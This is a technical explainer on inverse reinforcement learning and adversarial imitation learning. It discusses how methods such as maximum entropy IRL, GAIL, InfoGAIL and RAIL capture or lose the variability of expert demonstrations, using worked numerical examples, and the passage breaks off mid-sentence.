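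which is a *Boltzmann policy*. Suppose there are two actions and the better one is worth 1 more. The agent picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent always picks the best action, though it may still randomise between exact ties. Maximum entropy IRL usually fixes the temperature at 1 and lets the weights adjust, since doubling both the temperature and the rewards would leave the policy unchanged.

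A Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability. Gleave and Toyer point out that this allows a clumsy move to be explained as a random mistake, whereas if the model assumes a perfect expert, there might be no sensible reward that explains it. But it also means the agent can do things the expert never does. If a bad action is worth 5 less than the only alternative, the agent still takes it about once in 150 decisions.

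### Two experts with the same average

Suppose three routes home cross 0, 1 and 2 bridges respectively, and the number of bridges is the only feature. Expert A mostly takes the routes with 0 or 2 bridges, while Expert B nearly always takes the route with 1.

| | 0 bridges | 1 bridge | 2 bridges | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Expert B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1 | 0.20 |
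| Model fitted to either | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 | 0.67 |

With a weight of zero, the model takes each route a third of the time and crosses one bridge on average. This average matches both experts', so the gradient is zero and learning stops. The fitted model varies a little less than Expert A and more than three times as much as Expert B. It also implies that neither expert prefers one route over another.

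The uniform distribution would be a reasonable guess if the average were all we knew. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the maximum entropy distribution minimises the worst expected log loss when an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that match the average. Here the loss is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for either expert. If we had guessed B's frequencies and the true expert were A, the loss would have been 1.89. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) likewise describes the result as "the least biased explanation of the data". But in IRL we usually have the demonstrations themselves, which show how often each expert took each route. The method discards those frequencies and uses the cautious guess instead.

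The guess also depends on how the designer counts the options. If the city opens another one-bridge route, the model gives each of the four routes a probability of 25%. Half of its trips then cross one bridge, and the variance falls from 0.67 to 0.5 even if neither expert changes their behaviour.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each path a third of the probability. The turn-by-turn model splits the probability evenly at the first junction and again at the second, so the separate path gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. They regard the uneven split as a defect, because equally good paths should be equally likely. That is a sensible rule for a reward model, but we would need data on real drivers to know whether they split 33–33–33 or 50–25–25.

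### Adding the squared feature

The simplest remedy is to add the square of the number of bridges as a second feature. Matching the averages of $x$ and $x^2$ also matches the variance, since the variance is $\mathbb{E}[x^2] - \mathbb{E}[x]^2$. The model becomes

$$P(x) \propto e^{w_1 x + w_2 x^2}.$$

Both experts use the two extreme routes equally often, so $2w_1 + 4w_2 = 0$, or $w_1 = -2w_2$. The middle route is then $e^{-w_2}$ times as likely as either extreme. For Expert A that ratio is $20/40$, which gives $w_2 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. For Expert B it is $80/10$, so $w_2 = -\ln 8 \approx -2.08$. The model now reproduces both sets of frequencies exactly.

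The inferred rewards for 0, 1 and 2 bridges also change, to 0, −0.69 and 0 for Expert A and 0, 2.08 and 0 for Expert B. With two features, the method infers that Expert A avoids the middle route and Expert B strongly prefers it, whereas with one feature it inferred that both were indifferent. So the choice of features affects what we conclude the experts want, as well as how well the agent copies them.

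The match is exact because three routes leave only two free probabilities, and we used two features. With more options, the mean and variance don't determine the whole distribution. In the steering example, where steering can take any value, the maximum entropy distribution with the experts' mean and variance is the bell curve that crashes 38% of the time.

It also matters whether one squares the feature at each step or squares its total over the trip. Suppose the feature is 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn, and take the earlier driver who goes left at both junctions or right at both. Squaring the feature at each junction changes nothing, so a model without memory still chooses left or right independently and with equal probability at each one. If one instead squares the total number of left turns, the fitted policy approaches the driver's behaviour as the weight grows without limit.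 But a squared total is not a sum of separate rewards for each step, so the usual equations apply only if the state includes the running total.

In practice, designers have mostly built features by hand, squaring state variables and multiplying them together. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) shows that these polynomial features let a linear reward match the moments of the expert's state distribution, such as its mean and variance. The number of features grows quickly with their order. Ten state variables give 10 first-order features, 55 second-order features and 220 third-order features. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also uses terms up to the third order and warns that matching all of them may fail, because a limited set of demonstrations contains chance correlations that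 the expert's true behaviour does not. Both papers therefore select a subset of the features.

The most flexible reward would assign a separate value to every action in every state. The soft policy could then match any action frequencies, as long as no action has zero probability. In the states that the demonstrations cover, the data alone would determine the spread of actions. The entropy principle would still determine it in the other states, just as it fills in whatever the features leave unspecified when they are coarser than the behaviour.

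### What precision reveals

When someone threads a needle repeatedly, their hand movements vary a lot while reaching for it but very little as the thread meets the needle's eye. The small variance suggests that accuracy matters at that moment. *Optimal Control and Inverse Optimal Control by Distribution Matching* (Arenz, Abdulsamad and Neumann, 2016) builds on this idea by matching the mean and variance of the expert's positions at each time step.

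The link between spread and reward is easiest to see for a single free choice of position $y$. If the reward is $-k(y-m)^2$, a penalty for missing the target $m$, then its exponential is a bell curve with variance $1/(2k)$. So $k$ is half the *precision* (one divided by the variance). If one expert's hand lands within about 1 mm of the target and another's within about 10 mm, the inferred $k$ is 100 times as large for the first expert.

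For a whole movement, let $q_t$ be the distribution of the expert's positions at time $t$ and $p_t$ the agent's. The method solves

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_t H(\pi_t) - \sum_t \beta_t\, D(p_t\,\|\,q_t),$$

where $\beta_t$ sets how closely the agent must match the expert. At the solution, the reward for being at $y$ at time $t$ is $\beta_t\big(\log q_t(y) - \log p_t(y)\big)$ plus a constant. If both distributions are bell curves in one dimension, the coefficient of $y^2$ is

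$$\frac{\beta_t}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_{p,t}^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_{q,t}^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{p,t}^2$ and $\sigma_{q,t}^2$ are the two variances. It is negative, and so penalises straying, at the moments when the expert is more precise than the agent.

Arenz and colleagues found that ordinary maximum entropy IRL can miss the variance even with the right features. In a toy problem with one variable, gradient steps soon matched the mean but had not accurately matched the variance after a thousand iterations. An update based on the two precisions recovered the true reward in three iterations. On larger simulated systems, the ordinary method often failed to match the target distribution after several hours.

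The expert's precision alone doesn't determine the reward, because a hand's position also depends on where it was a moment ago and how the arm moves. Arenz and colleagues tested this on recorded handwriting, using a simple simulated pen. A method that ignored the pen's dynamics while learning the reward put too much weight on staying near the average path, so its letters varied too little. Their own method closely matched the spread of the recorded strokes.

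This work comes closer to measuring human spread than standard maximum entropy IRL does, but only for one kind of spread. A bell curve cannot represent two separate strategies, and matching the positions at each moment does not determine how positions at different moments are related over a whole run, as with the driver at the two junctions.

### Learning how random the expert is

Another approach is to learn the entropy term together with the reward. Suppose there are two equally busy junctions, and at each, one road saves five minutes. A driver takes the faster road 60% of the time at the first junction and 95% at the second. If minutes are the only feature, a model with one temperature gives the faster road a probability of 77.5% at both. With a separate temperature for each junction, the model fits both splits, and the temperature is about seven times as high at the first.

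Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed temperature with a function $\mu(s)$ of the state's features. The policy is then

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\mu(s)},$$

and the algorithm adjusts $\mu$ and the reward together to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. Their motivating example is a taxi driver looking for customers, who may choose more carefully in some parts of the city than in others.

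They tested the idea on 1,832 taxi trajectories from Borlänge in Sweden, holding back a fifth of them. The log-likelihood of the held-back trips rose from −566.4 to −523.4. If these figures are totals, a typical trip became about 12% more probable under the model. The share of trips on which the model matched at least 90% of the route rose from 63.5% to 67.1%. The gains are modest but probably real, since they appear on trips that weren't used to fit the model. It's harder to say what the learned function represents. For example, if some drivers take the slower road at the first junction for its view of the sea, and the features leave out the view, the model will record that preference as a high temperature.

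A learned temperature also doesn't help with the two experts and their bridges. With one feature, the model's probabilities can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay level as the number of bridges increases, whatever the temperature, and the best fit to either expert is still level. Temperature controls how strongly the agent favours the options with the highest reward, so it can't create a dip or a peak in the middle that isn't already in the reward.

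Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, learn several rewards and several temperatures at once. Each trajectory comes from one pairing of a reward with a temperature, and the algorithm infers the pairings without labels. The method must fix the scale of the rewards in advance for the temperatures to have a definite meaning. The researchers applied it to 140 yearly tracks from 79 white storks on their autumn migration. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured four rewards and three temperatures over models with a single temperature. Birds with higher fitted temperatures changed direction more, so the temperatures correspond to something visible in the tracks, but this doesn't show that those birds were choosing less carefully. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some of the irregular fliers were at the front, searching for rising air.

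*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) explains varying choices without learning a temperature. It assumes that people plan different numbers of steps ahead depending on the situation, and models each decision as a mixture of policies with different planning depths, all based on the same reward. The mixture could produce much of the variation that a Boltzmann model would attribute to temperature.

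Much other work still takes the temperature as given. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it as a known quantity. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests what happens when the assumed temperature is wrong. It simulates experts in small grid worlds at four levels of randomness, from random to optimal, and trains the learner on each expert under each of the four assumed levels. Assuming that an expert was slightly more random than they were did less harm than assuming they were slightly less random. The paper leaves the problem of learning the level from demonstrations to future work.

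### Maximising the learned reward

Everything so far concerns the policy that the model fits along with the reward. Engineers often want only the reward, to use with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Without the entropy term, there is always an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, so the spread of actions disappears unless several actions tie exactly for best.

For Expert B, the learned rewards are 0, 2.08 and 0, so an agent that maximises reward crosses one bridge every time, whereas the expert did so 80% of the time. Expert A's rewards of 0, −0.69 and 0 leave the two extreme routes tied. An agent that breaks the tie by taking the first option never crosses a bridge, so even its average number of crossings doesn't match the expert's. The guarantee that the features match holds for the soft policy but not for the policy that maximises the same reward.

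The commuter example shows that the spread of returns can grow even when choices stop varying. A 70–30 split implies a reward about 0.85 higher for the motorway, so an agent that maximises reward takes it every day. It therefore meets every motorway jam, and the standard deviation of its journey times rises from about 10 minutes to 12. It also drives 30 kilometres a day instead of an average of 25.5.

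An engineer can keep the spread by optimising the reward with the same entropy term and temperature that the model used. However, *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes how popular algorithms for maximum entropy reinforcement learning often adjust the temperature during training to hold the policy's entropy near a preset target. The commuter's 70–30 split has an entropy of about 0.61. With a target of 0.3, the agent would take the motorway about 91% of the time, and a different target would give a different split from the same demonstrations and learned reward.

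## Do adversarial imitation methods match the whole distribution?

A reward with a separate value for every action in every state can reproduce an expert's action frequencies, but nobody can write out such a reward for a walking robot. Adversarial imitation uses a neural network instead. The network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent learns to behave so that the network can't tell them apart. If training succeeds completely, the agent reaches each state and takes each action there as often as the expert does. In practice, agents trained this way often reproduce only some of the expert's strategies.

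### A classifier and a policy

Ho and Ermon named their method generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, because it adapts a technique for generating images. The agent needs demonstrations and somewhere to practise, usually a simulator. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the states and actions.
2. A gradient step improves a classifier $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a pair came from the agent rather than the expert.
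3. A reinforcement learning step improves the policy, with $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward. The agent therefore earns more for pairs that look like the expert's.

The classifier and the policy push the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a) + \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big) - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_{\pi_E}$ are the occupancy measures of the agent and the expert, $H$ is the causal entropy and $\lambda$ is its weight. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on almost all of their tasks.

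Suppose the commuter takes the motorway 70% of the time and the agent takes it 90% of the time. Given equal numbers of choices from each, the best classifier outputs $0.9/(0.9+0.7) \approx 0.56$ for the motorway and $0.1/(0.1+0.3) = 0.25$ for the side streets. The rewards are 0.58 and 1.39, so the agent shifts towards the side streets. Once it reaches a 70–30 split, the classifier outputs 0.5 for both routes. Both rewards are then 0.69, so favouring either route would not increase the agent's expected reward.

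The agent's 70–30 split comes from the demonstrations, not from a rule about entropy. But the two routes have equal rewards at the end of training, so the rewards no longer show which route the commuter prefers. This is why *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* does not fully count GAIL as an IRL method.

The policy also has to change slowly. If the classifier stayed as it was at 90–10, the agent would get the most reward by taking the side streets every day. The next classifier would then reward the motorway more, and the agent would keep switching between the two. GAIL limits how much the policy can change in each step.

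Abbeel and Ng's algorithm already had this two-player form, as Paul Christiano points out in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. The reward weights act as a linear classifier, and the policy learns to produce behaviour that the classifier can't distinguish from the expert's. Comparing the expert with every earlier policy, not just the latest one, keeps the two players from cycling through the same strategies. Christiano notes that the agent will reproduce "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstrations.

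A classifier may also rely on a difference that doesn't matter. In Christiano's example, a human sometimes collects a star in a video game, and the agent can't learn to do so. If the classifier uses the star to tell the two apart, the agent may chase stars and score few points, even if it could otherwise have matched the human's score.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with trained neural networks as the experts. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid, it equalled the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better than GAIL on a simple reaching task. These scores are average returns, so they don't measure whether GAIL matched the spread of the expert's behaviour. *RAIL* later found that on the humanoid, the worst tenth of a GAIL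 agent's trajectories fell far below the expert's.

### The duality with IRL

In maximum entropy IRL, the reward weights are the multipliers on the constraints that the policy's expected features match the expert's. Ho and Ermon instead constrain the occupancy measure at every state-action pair, $\rho_\pi(s,a) = \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)$. Each pair then has its own multiplier, and together the multipliers form a complete reward table. IRL finds the multipliers, and reinforcement learning with the entropy term finds the policy. Ho and Ermon prove that if the reward is unrestricted, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

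Exact matching is impractical with a limited number of demonstrations. Most pairs never appear in the data, so the agent would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty $\psi$ on the cost function, which is the negative of the reward. They show that IRL followed by reinforcement learning then solves

$$\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}),$$

where $\psi^*$, the convex conjugate of $\psi$, acts as a measure of mismatch. If $\psi$ allows only weighted sums of features with weights of length at most 1, the mismatch is the distance between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng. GAIL uses a penalty that allows far more flexible rewards. Its mismatch is, up to a constant, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*

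$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = D(P\,\|\,M) + D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

(Many texts halve this sum.)

The older IRL algorithms solve a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they change the reward. GAIL saves time by changing the reward and the policy together, in small steps.

### Why match single steps rather than whole trajectories?

GAIL's classifier takes one state and one action at a time as input. This suits reinforcement learning, which usually needs a reward for each step, and it requires less data than classifying whole trajectories. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that we really want to match the trajectory distribution, but the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so they match the occupancy measure instead.

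Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between two trajectory distributions is at least as large as the divergence between the corresponding average distributions of states and actions (their occupancies). So a small mismatch in occupancy doesn't guarantee a small mismatch in trajectories. An agent without memory that tosses a coin at each junction has zero occupancy divergence from the driver who goes left at both junctions or right at both, but the KL divergence from the driver's trajectories to the agent's is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

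If the expert's policy depends only on the current state, matching its occupancy measure exactly is enough to match the whole distribution over trajectories, because only one such policy has each occupancy measure. But small errors add up. Ke and colleagues show that the KL divergence from learner to expert for full trajectories is the number of steps times the average KL divergence between the two action distributions in the states the learner visits. An average of 0.01 per step becomes 1 over 100 steps.

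### Covering strategies or dropping them

Jensen–Shannon is only one way to measure the mismatch. Ke and colleagues, and independently Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, place the main imitation methods in one family. Let $P$ be the expert's distribution, $Q$ the learner's and $u(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$ the ratio between them. An *f-divergence* applies a convex function $f$ to this ratio and averages the result over the learner's behaviour:

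$$D_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[f(u(x))\big].$$

Choosing $f(u) = u\log u$ gives the KL divergence from expert to learner, and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives the one from learner to expert.

| Method | What it compares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Actions, in states the expert visited | KL from expert to learner |
| GAIL | Occupancy measures | Jensen–Shannon |
| AIRL | Occupancy measures | KL from learner to expert |
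| FAIRL | Occupancy measures | KL from expert to learner |

AIRL is a variant of GAIL that rewards the agent with the log of the ratio between the expert's occupancy and its own. Ghasemipour and colleagues, who created FAIRL by changing this reward, classify AIRL as a method that minimises the reverse KL divergence. *f-IRL* (2020) argues that it doesn't, because AIRL's classifier has a special form.

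To see why the direction matters, suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left 49% of the time and on the right 49% of the time, and hits it the other 2%. Learner A nearly always goes left, while Learner B picks among the three outcomes at random.

| | Left, hit, right | KL from expert to learner | KL from learner to expert | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
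| Learner B | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The KL divergence from expert to learner is lower for B, which covers both strategies but hits the obstacle a third of the time. Most of A's penalty comes from the right-hand side, where the expert goes 49 times as often. The KL divergence from learner to expert is lower for A, because the largest penalties are for doing what the expert rarely does, and B hits the obstacle almost 17 times as often as the expert.

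The Jensen–Shannon divergence also favours B here, but it does not always favour the same kind of learner. Suppose the expert never hits the obstacle and splits evenly between the two sides. A learner that always goes left has a divergence of 0.43. A learner that hits the obstacle with probability $q$ and splits the rest evenly has a lower divergence if $q$ is below one half, and a higher one if $q$ is above it. This may be why researchers disagree about GAIL. Ghasemipour and colleagues say it tends to settle on some strategies, while Ke and colleagues say it often blends them.

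Ke and colleagues tested a problem much like this one. The expert chose two of three actions equally often and never the third. The learner had to use one of three policies: always the first action, always the second, or a mixture that included the third. They computed the divergences exactly and found that minimising KL from learner to expert led to a single action, while minimising Jensen–Shannon or KL from expert to learner led to the mixture. In a small grid world where the expert went round a bad square in the middle, the learner again followed one of the expert's routes when minimising KL from learner to expert, while the other two divergences led to unsafe compromises.

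They conclude that KL divergence from learner to expert is the better choice, since copying one strategy is often enough to do the task. That is reasonable for a robot that only has to get past the obstacle, but not for an agent whose behaviour should vary as people's does.

If the policy can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, all these divergences reach zero for the same policy, so the choice of divergence matters much less. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) explains that the choice has a large effect because the policy is often a single Gaussian in each state, which usually can't match the expert.

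Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the two directions of the divergence on four simulated movement tasks. With four demonstrations of a running "half-cheetah", the average return was −62 for cloning, 8,043 for AIRL and 7,924 for FAIRL. Both adversarial methods also beat cloning by a wide margin on the other three tasks. So most of the gain came from matching the states the expert visits, not from the direction of the divergence. The experiment did not include experts with several strategies, so it can't show which direction preserves those strategies better.

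Average returns can hide differences in spread. On a hopping task with 32 demonstrations, AIRL and FAIRL scored 3,425 and 3,428 when they took the most probable action in each state. When they sampled their actions instead, FAIRL's score barely changed, at 3,415, but AIRL's fell to 2,524.

### How adversarial training loses strategies

A more flexible policy doesn't fully solve the problem, because training may never find the missing strategy. Suppose experts steer to −1 or +1 equally often to avoid an obstacle, and the agent always steers to −1. In theory, the classifier gives a very high reward for +1, since only experts go there. But the agent learns only from the actions it tries. A small change from −1 towards +1 takes it closer to the obstacle, where the experts never go, so the reward falls. The agent may keep steering to −1 unless it happens to try an action near +1.

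In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) attribute this *mode collapse* to adversarial training in general, since adversarial image generators also tend to produce only some of the kinds of image in their data. The training signal can also be misleading, so that an agent seems to match the expert when it doesn't. Ke and colleagues found that, for the policies that looked best, sample-based estimates of the Jensen–Shannon divergence were often much lower than the true values.

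One remedy is to use the Wasserstein distance, which shrinks as the agent's actions get closer to the experts'. If the agent moves half of its probability from −1 to 0.9, its Wasserstein distance from the experts falls from 1 to 0.05, but its Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from 0.43 to 0.69 because no expert steers to exactly 0.9. Real classifiers are smoother than this example assumes, so the contrast is less extreme in practice.

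### Giving each trajectory a code

Another remedy is to tell the policy which strategy to use. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, draw a code $c$ at the start of each trajectory and keep it fixed to the end. The policy becomes $\pi(a\mid s,c)$. To stop it from ignoring the code, a second network $Q$ tries to guess the code from the behaviour, and the agent gets a bonus of

$$\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c\mid\tau)] + H(c),$$

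where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the codes. The bonus is a lower bound on the *mutual information* between the code and the trajectory, or how much one reveals about the other. Li and colleagues also use the Wasserstein version of the adversarial objective to reduce collapse.

Li and colleagues tested InfoGAIL on a point moving around a plane, with unlabelled demonstrations of three different circular paths. Behavioural cloning drifted away from the circles, and GAIL produced circular paths but did not separate the three kinds. With InfoGAIL, each of three codes produced a different kind. They also tested it in a driving simulator, using images as input, and reported that different codes produced different human-like driving styles.

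The designer must choose the probabilities of the codes in advance, which matters if the strategies are not equally common. Suppose there are two equally likely codes and the commuter takes the motorway 70% of the time. The agent can match this by always taking the motorway under one code and taking it 40% of the time under the other, which gives a mutual information of about 0.27 nats. Giving each code its own route would raise the mutual information to 0.69 nats, but the split would be 50–50. The bonus therefore moves the agent away from the correct frequencies, by an amount that depends on the bonus's weight.

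InfoGAIL also doesn't ensure that the steps of a trajectory fit together. To save computation, $Q$ takes one state and action at a time as input, as the classifier does. Suppose the state for the driver who goes left twice or right twice shows the current junction but not the first turn. An agent could go left then right under one code, and right then left under the other. Each junction still has a 50–50 split, and each turn reveals the code perfectly. The objective scores this agent as highly as a perfect copy of the driver, although the driver never takes either of the agent's routes.

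Wang, Merel and colleagues avoid this problem by basing the code on a whole demonstration. They first train an encoder that compresses a demonstration into a list of numbers $z$, along with a policy that reproduces the demonstration from $z$. They then improve the policy with a classifier $D(s,a\mid z)$, which estimates whether a step fits that demonstration, so each demonstration in effect has its own reward. If $z$ records that the driver went left at the first junction, the classifier can penalise a right turn at the second. Running the policy on the encoding of a randomly chosen demonstration should also produce common strategies more often than rare ones.

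They tested this on a simulated two-legged walker, using 1,200 demonstrations from 60 neural network policies that walked forwards and backwards at different speeds and in different styles. GAIL with the same network design but without the encoder's code blended the styles together and produced much less variety. With the adversarial stage, the walker matched the speed of individual demonstrations better than with the encoder and cloned policy alone. The adversarial stage also reduced falls on a humanoid trained with 250 demonstrations in six styles.

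These are good results for copying one demonstration at a time. The evidence on variety is weaker because it comes from watching videos and from artificial experts. Wang and colleagues also did not measure whether the agent used each style as often as the experts did.

The method of Freymuth and colleagues keeps the information about the expert's preferences that GAIL's final classifier loses. Each classifier estimates the log of the ratio between the expert's probabilities and the current model's, and the learned reward is the sum of these estimates. In the commuter example, if the model starts at 50–50, the first classifier estimates $\ln(0.7/0.5) \approx 0.34$ for the motorway and $\ln(0.3/0.5) \approx -0.51$ for the side streets. When the model reaches 70–30, the next classifier adds nothing, but the summed reward is still 0.85 higher for the motorway.

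Freymuth and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians as the policy and minimise the KL divergence from learner to expert. With enough components, a policy needn't drop strategies even when trained with this divergence. In a test on distributions with up to 50 peaks, their method captured more peaks than the alternatives with the same number of components. In the path-planning task, their learned reward led a new policy to extra routes, while a version based on AIRL mostly found routes that had already come up in training.

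### Diversity is not the same as matching

The problem remains unsolved for adversarial methods. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, still lists difficulty with experts who have several strategies as a key limitation of GAIL. It says the result is a blurry average that matches no expert, which is mode averaging rather than the loss of whole strategies. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) says that when imitation methods fit single actions, one policy trained on many people's data also averages their behaviour and misses patterns that run through whole trajectories.

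*Imitation from Diverse Behaviors* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) aims for variety without trying to match the expert's frequencies. It combines adversarial imitation with *quality-diversity* search, which looks for a good policy for each of many kinds of behaviour. For a walking robot, the kinds differ in how much of the time each foot touches the ground. The agent gets a bonus of $1/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of past visits that went to the current kind, so the bonus is larger for rarer kinds. The classifier also takes the kind of behaviour as an input.

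Yu and colleagues trained on just four demonstrations for each of three simulated robots. On the humanoid, the method's total score across all kinds of behaviour was 12% higher than that of a search using the true reward. They found that Wasserstein training did little to stabilise this kind of search on its own, but helped much more when they applied it to a compressed version of the data.

A collection of policies like this is useful for a robot that needs fallbacks, but it includes behaviour that no demonstrator showed. It also doesn't specify how often to use each policy. If a person limps on one day in a hundred, the search tries to add a limping policy to the collection but doesn't record that it should be used 1% of the time.

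Other recent methods use a flexible model during training but not in the final agent. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative "teacher" that can represent several strategies. The teacher rewards the agent for expert-like behaviour and suggests actions in the states the agent visits. The method beat strong alternatives on six robot benchmarks and performed better than they did when demonstrations were noisy or scarce. But the agent's actions in each state follow a single Gaussian, which makes the agent fast to run and easy to train. A single Gaussian can't have two separate peaks, and minimising the squared error between the agent's actions and the teacher's suggestions pulls the agent towards the average of those suggestions.

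*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) finds collapse in diffusion policies too, so the problem is not unique to adversarial training. It is especially troublesome in traffic simulation, which has to reproduce the variety among drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, describes how simulated drivers trained together by adversarial imitation can all end up driving alike. The Symphony method addresses this, but according to the review, diversity and realism are still in tension. The review suggests starting from a cloned policy and weakening the classifier's signal in states where the expert's behaviour is ambiguous.

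## How can an agent match the expert's distribution of returns?

Adversarial imitation compares single steps, so an agent can match the expert on these while its returns over whole trajectories vary differently from the expert's. Some researchers address this by adding a measure of the worst cases to the usual objective. A newer approach compares the whole distribution of returns, but its guarantees so far cover only problems with a limited number of states, and its algorithms mostly require a known reward.

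### Adding the worst cases

The usual measure of the worst cases is CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories. Let $F^{-1}(u)$ be the return at the point where a fraction $u$ of trajectories do as badly or worse. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst possible return.

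CVaR is also the lowest expected return that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the trajectories, if no probability can grow by a factor of more than $1/\alpha$. For the fast van driver at $\alpha = 5\%$, the adversary can raise the chance of a crash from 1% to 20%. The expected return is then $0.2 \times -900 + 0.8 \times 100 = -100$, the same as the average over the worst 5% of trips.

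Singh and colleagues built their model of cautious drivers on this idea, extending earlier work by Majumdar and others. CVaR corresponds to one set of probabilities that a driver might guard against, and plain averaging corresponds to another.

One reason to use a set of probabilities is that people dislike unknown odds as well as bad ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single guess about the proportions in the second urn explains both preferences, but being cautious across a range of guesses does.

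Other researchers kept adversarial imitation and added CVaR to it. In RAIL, the method of Santara and colleagues, the classifier's scores give each trajectory a total cost, which is high if the trajectory looks unlike the expert's. The agent minimises the GAIL objective plus a weight times the CVaR of this cost. The table shows the average return over the worst tenth of trajectories on four simulated tasks:

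| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walking | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL improved on GAIL in all four tasks and in a fifth that involved reaching. But it overshot the expert by 39% on hopping and 71% on walking. Overshooting is welcome if the aim is a safe robot, but it doesn't match the expert. RAIL's objective doesn't include the expert's CVaR, so RAIL reduces the agent's risk whatever the expert's attitude to risk.

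Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, pointed out this gap and put the expert's CVaR back in. If $C^\pi$ is the total cost of a trajectory under policy $\pi$, their agent solves

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[C^\pi] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^{\pi_E}),$$

where CVaR now averages over the highest costs. The agent doesn't know the true cost, so a classifier again supplies one, and training compares the agent's worst trajectories with the expert's worst trajectories.

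They also cast some doubt on the evidence that GAIL has bad tails. They ran the same GAIL code that Santara and colleagues appear to have used and did not see such poor results. This did not surprise them, since the simulated robots behave deterministically and all the randomness comes from the policies. They therefore added noise to the tasks for their own tests.

In one test, the agent balanced a pole on a cart, and some of its pushes had a random strength. GAIL's average return of 296 was fairly close to the expert's 333, but over the worst 30% of trajectories GAIL averaged 109 and the expert 294. RAIL averaged 163 over its worst 30%, and the new method 208. These figures cover the policies from the last 100 rounds of training. When Lacotte and colleagues kept only the ten policies with the best averages over the worst 30%, those averages rose to 258 for GAIL, 229 for RAIL and 278 for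 the new method. Much of GAIL's gap therefore seems to come from policies that got worse again between rounds, not from a lasting difference in how GAIL handles risk.

### What one tail number leaves out

Compare the fast van driver with a clumsy one, who earns 100 on 95% of trips and loses 100 on the other 5% after scraping the van:

| Driver | Mean return | Average over worst 5% | Worst trip |
|---|---|---|---|
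| Fast | 90 | −100 | −900 |
| Clumsy | 90 | −100 | −100 |

An agent that matches the clumsy driver's mean and CVaR at 5% could still learn to crash the van. Adding the CVaR at 1% would distinguish these two drivers, but other drivers with different distributions of returns would share all three numbers. A tail measure also does not show how the returns above the tail vary.

Lazzati and Metelli also object that both adversarial methods train Markovian policies. In general, the best policy for a CVaR objective depends on the reward so far. For example, a commuter who wants to avoid very late arrivals may need to choose differently at the same junction depending on how long the trip has already taken.

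### Comparing whole distributions

Lazzati and Metelli propose to choose the policy whose return distribution $\eta^\pi$ is closest to the expert's in Wasserstein distance:

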